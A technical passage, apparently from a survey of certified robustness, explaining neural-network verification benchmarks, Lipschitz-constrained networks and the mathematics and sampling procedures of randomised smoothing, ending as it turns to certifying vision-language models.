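The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool settled all but one of the problems on the image generators, which have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that vary. It left 40 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems unsettled, although those networks have fewer than four million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the CIFAR-100 set, had excluded images that a simple version of the linear bounds could certify, so the tool would settle a larger share of problems on ordinary images.

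The competition also included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of the 18 VGG-16 problems change only a single pixel, so including it doesn't show that tools can verify a network of that size against changes to the whole image. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) write in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that leading verifiers can handle more than a million neurons for some properties, but that going beyond a few million is still difficult. The limit of about 100,000 activations that researchers gave in 2019 is therefore out of date, though commercial vision models are still far beyond what verifiers can handle.

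Even on networks of moderate size, timeouts can make the results hard to interpret. For one set of problems, Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with a method meant to make them certifiable. He ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. At an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one network had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with timeouts on 6.58% of the images, and a wider version had 60.28%, with timeouts on 14.33%. If every image that timed out were both correctly classified and robust, the figures would be 72.62% and 74.61%, so these results don't establish which network is more robust.

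Verification tools can also give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the 13 tools, including 94 cases for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Even if a method is sound, its code can have bugs, and Manino and colleagues point out that rounding errors in the running network can invalidate a proof that assumes exact arithmetic. A counterexample is easy to check, but users currently have to trust the tool when it returns a verdict of "safe". The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

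### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

We can also design a network to be easy to verify. If the score gap has Lipschitz constant L, a single evaluation at x certifies the whole region when the gap at x divided by L is at least the allowed radius. This is only useful if L is small and we can calculate it.

For layers applied one after another, the product of their Lipschitz constants is a valid Lipschitz constant for the whole network. In the example, the first layer turns (x1, x2) into (x1 + x2, x1 − x2), which multiplies every ℓ2 distance by exactly √2. The ReLU step never increases a distance. The last layer subtracts h1 and h2 from 3, which can multiply a distance by at most √2. The product is 2, and y is 3 at the centre, so the prediction is class A at every point whose ℓ2 distance from the centre is less than 3/2.

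The corners of the square are √2 (about 1.41) from the centre, so one evaluation certifies the whole square. Interval bounds and linear relaxation both failed to do that without splitting. The radius is exact because y falls to zero at (1.5, 0).

This works so well because the first layer stretches every direction equally. An ordinary trained layer stretches some directions much more than others, and the direction it stretches most is usually not the one the next layer stretches most. The product of the layers' constants then greatly overstates how fast the scores can change. Twenty layers, each with a constant of 2, would give a bound of more than a million, and the certified radius would be tiny.

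Researchers avoid this by building networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product of the constants is 1 however deep the network is. The layers usually use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Because orthogonal layers preserve distances, the bound is much less likely to overstate the change. It is difficult to keep the matrices orthogonal during training without making training too slow.

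Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this approach to networks with one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. An ordinary training step would make a matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so they multiply the matrix by a small rotation instead. Calculating the rotation exactly takes a lot of computation, but a few terms of a series are accurate enough when the steps are small. Once per pass through the training data, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one to remove the accumulated error.

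The network also has to combine information from different parts of the image. Most image networks use convolutions, which replace each value with a weighted sum of its neighbours. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. It replaces ReLU with the absolute value of some channels, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 1. It doesn't use attention, the central mechanism of transformer networks, because attention has no simple Lipschitz bound.

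On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the two-billion-parameter version reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, with a separate network trained for each radius. The network trained for the smaller radius classified 57.0% of unaltered images correctly, and the one trained for the larger radius 41.0%. So a user has to choose the radius before training, and training for a larger radius lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Even the smaller radius covers only very small changes. An attacker could change one colour value of one pixel by 36 of the 255 levels, or every value in a 224 × 224 photograph by less than a tenth of a level.

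Still, this was clear progress for Lipschitz networks, as the best earlier result that Hu and colleagues list at radius 1 was 14.2%. Larger networks seem to do better, especially wider ones. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer network four times as wide raised its certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, while going from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 set, a larger network did better on unaltered images but worse at the largest radius tested, apparently because there was too little data. How these results compare with randomised smoothing depends on the noise level and base model chosen for smoothing.

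### What each method requires

All of these methods need the network's weights. Someone who can only send inputs to a commercial classifier and read its answers cannot calculate bounds on its hidden units or find its Lipschitz constant.

Solver-based search and branch and bound also need a rule for every type of layer. ReLU units are convenient because they have only two linear parts, but other functions need their own relaxations. Bright, another VNN-COMP entry, handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU units, while α,β-CROWN also covers recurrent networks, transformers and several smooth functions. Networks can still be hard to verify even when a tool supports all their layers. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the α,β-CROWN team had replaced a standard transformer component with a simpler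 one.

These verifiers can analyse a trained network without changing it. In practice, they certify many more images if the network was specially trained to keep its bounds tight, but this training usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. At the common CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, the better of Kaulen's two networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49% but classified only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly. The ordinary ResNet-18 in the PRBench comparison classified 94.85% of them correctly.

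A Lipschitz network needs special layers and training, but it gives a certificate after a single evaluation, with no search or timeouts. The certificate applies only to that network, so the owner of an existing classifier has to replace it with a Lipschitz network and accept whatever accuracy the replacement achieves.

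## Averaging over noise and the radius it proves

Randomised smoothing takes an existing network, the base classifier f, and builds a second classifier, the smoothed classifier g, from f's predictions on noisy copies of the input. It leaves f unchanged, and the certificate applies to g.

To define g(x), add random noise ε to x, run f on x + ε and note the class. Over all possible draws of the noise, f returns each class with some probability, and g returns the class with the highest one:

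g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The notation N(0, σ²I) means that each feature gets an independent draw from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The noise level σ is the same for every input. If f labels 90% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", 7% "dog" and 3% other things, then g returns "cat", and the top-class probability p_A is 0.9. g returns "cat" even if f labels the original photograph "dog". If two classes tie for first, g is undefined.

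Although its definition involves noise, g is deterministic, because the base classifier, the input and σ fix the probabilities. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a deep network, so in practice they must be estimated from a sample.

The one-feature network described earlier changes class only in the strip between t = 0.545 and t = 0.555, where its score gap dips below zero. With σ = 0.1, about 4% of the noisy copies of 0.55 land in this strip. At t = 0.55, f therefore returns the unusual class while g returns the usual one with p_A = 0.96, so an attacker who finds the strip can change the answer of f but not that of g.

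### Why the smoothed classifier cannot change abruptly

The noisy copies of x form a cloud centred on x, and those of x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. If δ is short compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily. The classifier f gives a point the same class whichever cloud it came from, so the class probabilities at x and x + δ can differ only as much as the clouds do.

We can put a number on that difference. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below a, so that Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The region where the clouds differ most is everything on x's side of the flat surface halfway between the two centres. The first cloud has a share Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) of its points there and the second has the remainder, 1 − Φ(‖δ‖/2σ), so no class probability can change by more than

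2Φ(‖δ‖/2σ) − 1.

All lengths in this section are ℓ2 lengths. With σ = 0.5 and ‖δ‖ = 0.4, the limit is 0.31. If f returns class A for 90% of the noisy copies of x, it must return A for at least 59% of those of x + δ, so g returns A at both points. This holds no matter how jagged f's decision boundary is, because the limit depends only on σ and ‖δ‖.

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula either. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation in every feature is the same in every direction, so we can rotate the axes until δ lies along one of them. The clouds then differ only along that axis. Moving the centre by 0.4 therefore has the same effect with 150,528 features as with one.

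This also explains why the noise must be much larger than the perturbations it protects against. For the 224 × 224 photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of σ√d, or about 194. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these large random perturbations "drown out" the small adversarial ones. Random draws from inside the allowed ball barely move the input in any one direction, but smoothing noise moves it about σ in every direction, which is comparable to the radius we want to certify. A flat boundary at that distance from the input therefore puts a noticeable share of the noisy samples on the other side, which lowers p_A.

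### Finding the worst base classifier

The overlap argument gives a looser bound than necessary, because it subtracts the same amount from p_A whether p_A is 0.6 or 0.99. To get an exact bound, we need to find the base classifier that returns A least often around x + δ, among all those that return A with probability p_A around x. Cohen and colleagues find it as follows for two classes, A and B.

Fix one perturbation δ. A base classifier assigns some region of the input space to A, and that region must contain a share p_A of the cloud around x. The worst base classifier is the one whose region contains as little as possible of the cloud around x + δ. To find it, compare how dense the two clouds are at each point z. Dividing the formula for the second bell curve by the formula for the first gives

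density around x + δ / density around x = exp(δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ²).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), so it rises as z moves in the direction of δ and stays the same as z moves perpendicular to δ.

The worst region consists of the points with the lowest ratios, with the cutoff set so that the region contains a share p_A of the first cloud. These points add the least of the second cloud for a given amount of the first. The region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface, and the surface is perpendicular to δ.

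No other region with the same share of the first cloud can have a smaller share of the second. Let t be the ratio of the second cloud's density to the first's on the flat surface. Any other such region must leave out part of the half-space and add a part beyond the surface that contains the same amount of the first cloud, say m. The added part contains at least t·m of the second cloud, because the ratio there is at least t, while the omitted part contains at most t·m. The exchange therefore cannot reduce the region's share of the second cloud.

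This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933 by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. They showed that the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample, at a given rate of false alarms, compares the ratio of the two densities with a threshold. In the smoothing proof, the base classifier takes the place of the test.

It remains to calculate how much of the second cloud the half-space contains. Write Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of Φ, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90% of a standard Gaussian lies below 1.28. Along the direction of δ, the noise is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ. A half-space that contains a share p_A of the first cloud therefore has its surface at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The second cloud's centre is ‖δ‖ further along in the same direction, so the half-space contains a share

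Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of it. This is the lowest probability of class A at x + δ that any base classifier with this p_A can produce. With two classes, g returns A whenever the probability is above 1/2. Since Φ(a) is above 1/2 exactly when a is positive, g is certain to return A for every δ with

‖δ‖ < R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The condition does not depend on the direction of δ, so the certified region is an ℓ2 ball. If p_A is 1/2 or less, the formula gives no positive radius and there is no certificate.

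With σ = 0.5, a top-class probability of 0.9 gives R = 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. At distance 0.4, which is 0.8 standard deviations, class A still has a probability of at least Φ(1.28 − 0.8), or about 0.685. The overlap argument gives a lower bound of only 0.59. The table compares the two methods for several values of p_A, all with σ = 0.5.

| p_A at x | Radius from overlap alone | Certified radius R | Lowest probability of A at distance 0.4 |
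|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.685 |
| 0.99 | 0.66 | 1.16 | 0.94 |
| 0.999 | 0.67 | 1.55 | 0.99 |

The exact bound matters most when f returns A for nearly all noisy copies of the input. The overlap radius cannot exceed 0.68 at this noise level, but R grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. R is infinite only at p_A = 1, which would require f to return A at essentially every point in the input space, because Gaussian noise can reach all of them.

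### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the probability of A can fall below one half while A is still the most frequent class. A certificate then has to bound how much probability any other class can gain. Let p_B be the probability of the second most likely class at x.

The worst case for B is the mirror image of the worst case for A. To give B as much as possible of the cloud around x + δ, a base classifier would assign it the points where the density ratio is highest. These form a half-space on the far side, and B's probability can rise to at most

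Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ).

Class A stays in first place as long as its lowest possible probability is above the highest possible probability of every rival. Since Φ is an increasing function, we can compare the expressions inside it:

Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ.

Solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general form of the theorem:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

When there are two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −Φ⁻¹(p_A), so this reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

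The general form can certify a much larger radius when the remaining probability is spread over several rivals. Suppose σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.6. If a single rival has the other 0.4, R is 0.13. If no rival has more than 0.1, R is 0.38. It can even certify a radius when A has less than half the probability. For example, p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.2 give a radius of about 0.18.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless used the two-class formula in their experiments. They found that when f does not return A, it usually returns a single runner-up class, so setting p_B to 1 − p_A shrinks the certified radius only slightly. It never overstates the radius, because no other class can have a probability above 1 − p_A.

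The theorem also holds if we replace p_A with any lower bound on it and p_B with any upper bound. This makes it usable in practice, because a sample of noisy copies can give us such bounds but not the exact probabilities.

### Where the infinite set of perturbations went

The certificate still covers infinitely many perturbations, without anyone having to test them. The proof replaces the unknown network with the worst base classifier that has the same p_A, for which a formula gives the result at every δ. Solving for δ then gives every perturbation for which A keeps its majority. For the linear classifier, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality likewise removed the need to test each perturbation.

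The only number left to measure is p_A at x, though the general form of the theorem also needs p_B. Certifying x does not require running f or g at any input the attacker might choose. The proof does not depend on the weights of f, its number of layers or the type of its units. It works for any function that maps an input to a class, including a randomised one.

There are infinitely many noisy copies of x, but p_A is an average over them, and a random sample can estimate an average with a known margin of error. The original claim was about the worst point, which a sample can miss. Missing a strip that occupies 10^−49 of the cloud does no harm here, because the strip has almost no effect on p_A or g.

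The guarantee covers only g. In the one-feature example with σ = 0.1, the certified radius at t = 0.54 is about 0.175, but f changes class 0.005 from that point. Someone who certifies g but deploys f, because a single evaluation is faster, has no guarantee.

### A Lipschitz constant that comes from the noise

We can reach the same theorem by way of Lipschitz constants. Define a score for class A by applying Φ⁻¹ to its smoothed probability:

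s(x) = Φ⁻¹(P(f(x + ε) = A)).

With two classes, this score is positive exactly when g returns A. The lower bound from the half-space argument becomes s(x + δ) ≥ s(x) − ‖δ‖/σ. Exchanging the roles of x and x + δ gives the matching upper bound, so for any two inputs

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ ‖x − x′‖/σ.

So s has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, whatever f is. This result appeared in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (Levine, Singla and Feizi, 2019) and *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), soon after Cohen and colleagues released their theorem. It is more general than theirs because it holds for the smoothed version of any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the confidence a network gives to a class.

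Dividing any Lipschitz score's value at x by its Lipschitz constant gives a certified distance. Here that distance is s(x) ÷ (1/σ) = σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is R again, so measuring the score at x alone certifies the whole ball of radius R around x.

LipNeXt has to constrain every layer of its network to get a known Lipschitz constant. In smoothing, the constant comes from the noise, so f can be arbitrarily irregular. If we treat f's output as 1 for class A and 0 for any other class, f itself has no finite Lipschitz constant, because its output jumps at the decision boundary.

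The rescaling by Φ⁻¹ is needed because the smoothed probability can change faster at some values than at others. In the worst case, f has a flat boundary. When p_A is 0.5, the boundary runs through the middle of the cloud, where the noise is densest, so a small move carries a lot of the cloud across it. The same move carries much less across when p_A is 0.99, because the boundary is then out in the tail.

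*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves the exact bound and applies it to a score based on a network's internal representation of the input. Let φ be the height of the standard bell curve. When the smoothed probability is p, it can change by at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ per unit of distance, which is about 0.40/σ at p = 0.5 but only 0.027/σ at p = 0.99. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)). Multiplying the limit by this slope shows that Φ⁻¹(p) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance at every p.

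Without the rescaling, we would have to assume the steepest rate, 0.40/σ, everywhere. With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 would then certify a radius of 0.50 instead of 0.64, and a p_A of 0.99 would certify 0.61 instead of 1.16.

### How much larger the true radius can be

The radius R is tight, meaning that no proof can get a larger one from p_A alone. The worst base classifier in the proof is a real classifier with a flat boundary and exactly the measured p_A at x. For any δ longer than R, placing that boundary perpendicular to δ produces a smoothed classifier that returns B at x + δ. If we know only p_A, we cannot rule out that f is this classifier, so we cannot certify any point further than R from x. Cohen and colleagues prove the same for the general form, where p_A and p_B are both known.

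For a linear base classifier, R is also the true distance to the nearest class change. Smoothing leaves such a classifier unchanged, because more than half of the noisy points around an input always fall on the input's side of a flat boundary. In the earlier example, w = (3, 4), x = (1, 1) and the boundary is 1.4 away. With σ = 0.5, p_A is Φ(2.8), or 0.997, and R is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. With σ = 1, p_A falls to Φ(1.4), or 0.92, and R is still 1.4. More noise therefore increases the radius only if p_A falls more slowly than it would for a flat boundary at a fixed distance.

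For other base classifiers, the smoothed classifier's true radius can be much larger than R. In the one-feature example, the strip contains at most about 4% of the noise, wherever the noise is centred. The smoothed classifier therefore returns the usual class for every t, and its true radius is infinite, but the theorem certifies only about 0.175 at t = 0.55. Cohen and colleagues give a more extreme example. Suppose σ is 1, and f returns B between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else. At zero, p_A is 0.54 and R is 0.1. But the band contains less than half of the noise even when the noise is centred on it, so g returns A everywhere.

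If we know p_A exactly, the theorem is therefore a sound but incomplete verifier for g. A method that used more information about f could sometimes certify a larger radius.

To see how large the gap is for a real network, Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They ran 20 steps of projected gradient descent on images that it had classified correctly and certified, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noise samples at each step. The attack found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%, so the true radius is less than twice the certified one for about half the images.

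Those percentages are lower limits, because the attack was weak. It looked for the perturbation with the highest average loss (again −log of the correct class's probability) over noisy copies. To change g's answer, an attacker has to make f wrong on enough of the noisy copies, however badly wrong it is on each. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch.

The two aims can conflict. Suppose there are two classes and ten noisy copies. One perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 on nine copies and one in a million on the tenth. A second gives it 0.4 on all ten. The average loss is 1.84 for the first and 0.92 for the second, so the attack selects the first. But f still classifies nine of the ten copies correctly under the first perturbation, and gets all ten wrong under the second.

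Salman and colleagues instead average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the example, the average probability of the correct class is 0.54 for the first perturbation and 0.40 for the second, so their attack chooses the second. They tested the attack on the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Cohen and colleagues trained. With one noise sample per step, it did worse than an ordinary attack on f. It became stronger with more samples, up to about 128, and the accuracy under attack moved closer to the certified accuracy. They did not repeat the ImageNet experiment at 1.5R and 2R, so the true percentages there remain unknown.

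### From differential privacy to the exact radius

Researchers averaged predictions over noise before anyone could prove it worked. Cohen and colleagues list two papers from 2017 and 2018 that proposed similar defences without a guarantee. The first proof came from research on privacy.

A randomised procedure is differentially private if changing one record in a database barely affects the probability of any output. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues noticed that this resembles robustness if we treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), they used this resemblance to build PixelDP, a defence that produced the first certifiably robust classifier for ImageNet.

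A standard privacy theorem for Gaussian noise gives an inequality of the form

P(A around x) ≤ e^β · P(A around x + δ) + γ,

where β and γ are small when δ is short compared with σ. This prevents A's probability from falling too far, and the same inequality with the inputs exchanged prevents B's from rising too far. The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖ for which A is still sure to win, after choosing the best β.

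The bound is valid but loose. In the form Cohen and colleagues derive, it gives a radius of about 0.20 for σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, compared with 0.64 from the exact theorem. The privacy theorem also requires β to be at most 1, which limits the radius to about 0.57σ even if f returns A on every noisy copy.

Later in 2018, Li, Chen and colleagues proved a larger radius in *Second-Order Adversarial Attack and Certifiable Robustness*. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, it is proportional to (‖δ‖/σ)². Running f on both clouds cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the clouds limits how much the class probabilities at x and x + δ can differ. Li, Chen and colleagues then calculated the smallest divergence at which another class could overtake A.

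The Rényi divergence bound came closer to the exact answer, but a divergence still reduces the difference between the two noise distributions to a single number. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 proof uses the density ratio at every point, so it loses none of that information. Their radius is much larger than that of Lecuyer and colleagues and moderately larger than the one from the Rényi divergence.

Salman and colleagues then gave the shorter Lipschitz proof of the same radius. They also reported much higher certified accuracy, which they point out came from training a better base classifier, not from a new way of certifying it. The radius was already the largest that could be certified for Gaussian noise and a known p_A.

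More recent work extends the idea to other kinds of randomness. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, consider an attacker who can alter both the training data and the input. They treat training and prediction as one function and smooth it by training on random subsets of the data with noisy features and labels. The density ratio then involves an enormous number of possible subsets, which makes a Neyman–Pearson proof impractical. They therefore return to divergences, which let them bound each source of randomness separately and combine the results.

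## Computing the certificate from a finite sample

The radius formula needs p_A, but a deep network divides the input space into too many pieces to calculate p_A exactly. The procedure instead uses a sample of noisy copies of the input to compute a lower bound on p_A. It has to limit how often this bound exceeds the true p_A, because the certificate may then be false. A bound that is lower than necessary only makes the radius smaller.

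### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues call their procedure CERTIFY. The user chooses the noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and the failure probability α. It then works as follows:

1. Draw n₀ noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as the guess for A.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, run f on each, and count the votes for A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound on p_A that exceeds the true value with probability at most α.
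4. If the bound is above 1/2, return class A and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Cohen and colleagues normally used n₀ = 100, n = 100,000 and α = 0.001.

The lower bound comes from a method that C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The classifier labels each noisy copy A with probability p_A, independently of the others, so the number of copies labelled A follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would have probability exactly α. If the true p_A were lower, a count that high would have probability below α. The method uses the binomial distribution rather than a bell-curve approximation, so it is valid for any n.

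Suppose σ = 0.5 and A gets 9,000 of 10,000 votes. With α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is about 0.890. Φ⁻¹(0.890) is about 1.23, so the certified radius is about 0.61. If we knew p_A was exactly 0.9, the radius would be about 0.64, so sampling uncertainty reduces the radius by only about 0.03.

CERTIFY needs fresh draws in step 2 because part of the winning class's lead in a vote may be due to chance. Suppose f returns A and B almost equally often. With probability about α, a batch of draws favours A so heavily that the bound for A is too high. With the same probability, it favours B that heavily. A procedure that picks the winner and calculates its bound from the same batch would issue a false certificate in either case, which doubles the failure probability. With separate batches, the class is fixed before the second batch is drawn, so the certificate is false only if that batch favours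 the chosen class too heavily. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the algorithm that uses one batch for both steps. An implementation of that version should calculate the bound with α/2.

A wrong guess in step 1 does little harm. If f returns A for 55% of noisy copies and B for the rest, B leads after 100 draws about 13% of the time. When that happens, CERTIFY almost always abstains after the second batch. The input gets no certificate, but with σ = 0.5 and 10,000 draws, a correct guess would have given a radius of only about 0.04.

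### The ceiling on the radius

When all n votes go to A, the Clopper–Pearson bound has a simple form. A class with probability p wins every vote with probability pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This ceiling applies even if f returns A for every input, in which case the true radius is infinite. The table shows the ceiling for α = 0.001 and the radius when A gets 90% of the votes.

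| Draws (n) | Radius with 90% of votes, σ = 0.5 | Radius with all votes, σ = 0.5 | Ceiling for any σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.60 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.63 | 1.91 | 3.81σ |

When the top class gets 90% of the votes, going beyond 10,000 draws gains little. Extra draws help more when f is almost unanimous, but the gains still shrink, and a million draws would raise the ceiling only to about 4.35σ. Cohen and colleagues say that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 draws, but their own formula gives about 218,000. The ceiling is also why certified accuracy in their graphs falls gradually as the radius grows and then drops straight to zero.

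### Predicting without a radius

Someone who wants only g's answer at x can use PREDICT, a procedure from Cohen and colleagues that takes less computation. It draws n noisy copies of x and compares the votes for the two leading classes. If those two classes were equally likely, each vote for one or the other would be like a fair coin toss. PREDICT returns the leader if fair tosses would produce a split at least this lopsided with probability at most α, and otherwise abstains. The probability that it returns a class other than g(x) is at most α.

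With 100 votes split between two classes and α = 0.001, the leader needs at least 67. It can win with fewer if the other votes are spread over many classes. For example, 40 votes are enough if the runner-up has 12. CERTIFY would abstain in that case, because its two-class formula needs a bound above one half.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 draws and was right on 65% of the images. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 draws, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

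Those rates are for ordinary images. An attacker can make PREDICT abstain far more often, even inside the certified radius, but can't make it return the wrong class. The certificate guarantees that A stays ahead at every point in the ball, but its lead may be very small near the edge. For example, with two classes, σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64, and A's probability can be as low as 0.53 at a distance of 0.6. The smoothed classifier g still returns A there, but PREDICT needs 67 votes from 100 draws to do so and would get them less than 1% of the time, so it would nearly always abstain.

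Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear margin. In the two-class case, A's probability stays at or above a chosen level q for every perturbation shorter than

σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

If q is 0.8, PREDICT with 100 draws abstains less than once in a thousand runs, but the radius in the example falls from 0.64 to 0.22. With 10,000 draws, q = 0.533 is enough for the same reliability, and the radius is about 0.60. If forced abstentions are unacceptable, each prediction needs more draws or the radius must be smaller.

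### What the failure probability covers

The failure probability α is over the random noise drawn for one certificate, with the input, the network and g fixed. With α = 0.001, repeated runs of CERTIFY on the same input would return a false certificate at most once in a thousand runs, on average. This bound assumes independent Gaussian draws, which a faulty random-number generator may not produce.

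α bounds the probability that the procedure returns a false certificate, not the probability that an attack succeeds. If a certificate is true, no perturbation inside the radius changes g's answer, but if it is false, at least one does, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time. α also does not measure whether the class is correct.

False certificates are probably rarer than α in practice. A bound on p_A that is slightly too high makes the radius slightly too large, but the certificate is false only if g changes class inside that radius. For most networks and inputs, the true radius is larger than the theorem can prove, which leaves some room for error.

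The guarantee still allows false certificates to accumulate. Among 10,000 certificates at α = 0.001, the expected number of false ones is at most ten. If each certificate uses its own draws, the chance of more than 21 false ones is below 0.1%. On a test set of 10,000 images, 21 false certificates would overstate certified accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy for this reason, and they found the difference negligible when α is small.

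Someone who needs every certificate to be true needs a smaller α. With α = 10⁻⁷ for each of the 10,000 certificates, the chance that any of them is false is at most 10,000 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.001. The smaller α reduces the certified radii only slightly. The ceiling depends on α only through its logarithm, so with 100,000 draws it falls from 3.81σ to about 3.60σ. In the example with 9,000 votes out of 10,000, the radius falls from 0.61 to 0.60.

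Running CERTIFY repeatedly on one input and keeping the largest radius also raises the failure probability, which may be as high as 5α after five runs. Sampling until the radius looks good causes the same problem, because the Clopper–Pearson bound assumes that n was fixed in advance.

### The cost of sampling

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 draws. They used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a single consumer graphics card. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours.

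The time per image has not fallen since, partly because networks have grown. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports 123.5 seconds for the same number of draws on ImageNet, with a vision transformer and a data-centre GPU. On a small device, the Raspberry Pi 4, even a compact CIFAR-10 network took 691 seconds per image.

A confidence sequence can save time by letting the user stop sampling early without weakening the guarantee. Its bounds all hold at once with probability 1 − α, so the user can look at the votes after every draw and stop at any point. Lin and colleagues timed a version by Voracek, which treats the votes as bets against a proposed value of p_A. This version cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds. At a radius of 0.5, its certified accuracy was 45.6%, compared with 45.4% for ordinary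 sampling.

### Drawing fewer samples

A smaller n also leaves the certificates just as reliable, since the Clopper–Pearson bound accounts for the sample size, but it makes their radii smaller. Seferis and colleagues worked out how much smaller.

Their argument starts from the bell-curve approximation to the Clopper–Pearson bound. If p̂ is the observed share of votes for A, the bound is roughly

p̂ − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n),

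where z depends on α and is about 3.29 for α = 0.001. They put this into the radius formula, use a simple approximation to Φ⁻¹, and average over inputs whose p_A is mostly above 0.7. The result is

average radius with n draws / average radius with unlimited draws ≈ 1 − 1.64z/√n.

For α = 0.001, the formula gives 46% of the full radius with 100 draws, 83% with 1,000 and 95% with 10,000. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 draws takes ten times the computation and adds only three or four percentage points. The formula describes an average and becomes unreliable for small n, where the bell curve fits poorly. In the example where A gets 90% of the votes, 100 draws give 59% of the full radius rather than 46%.

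Seferis and colleagues tested the formula on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes an image and a text prompt and replies in text. With 100 draws, the average radius was about half that with 10,000, as the formula predicts, and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. On four data-centre GPUs, 100 draws took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38 seconds. Any number of draws up to about 50 took roughly 1.6 seconds, because the GPUs could process them all at once.

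### Certifying a model that replies in text

Smoothing needs a class to count votes for, but LLaVA returns sentences. Two noisy copies of an image may produce replies that differ in wording but not in meaning, so treating each distinct sentence as a class would split the vote among thousands of classes. Seferis and colleagues add a second model, which they call an oracle, to turn each reply into a class. They describe three versions:

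- For content moderation, the oracle labels each reply harmful or harmless.
- For a robot with a fixed list of commands, each command is a class, and the oracle only corrects typing errors.
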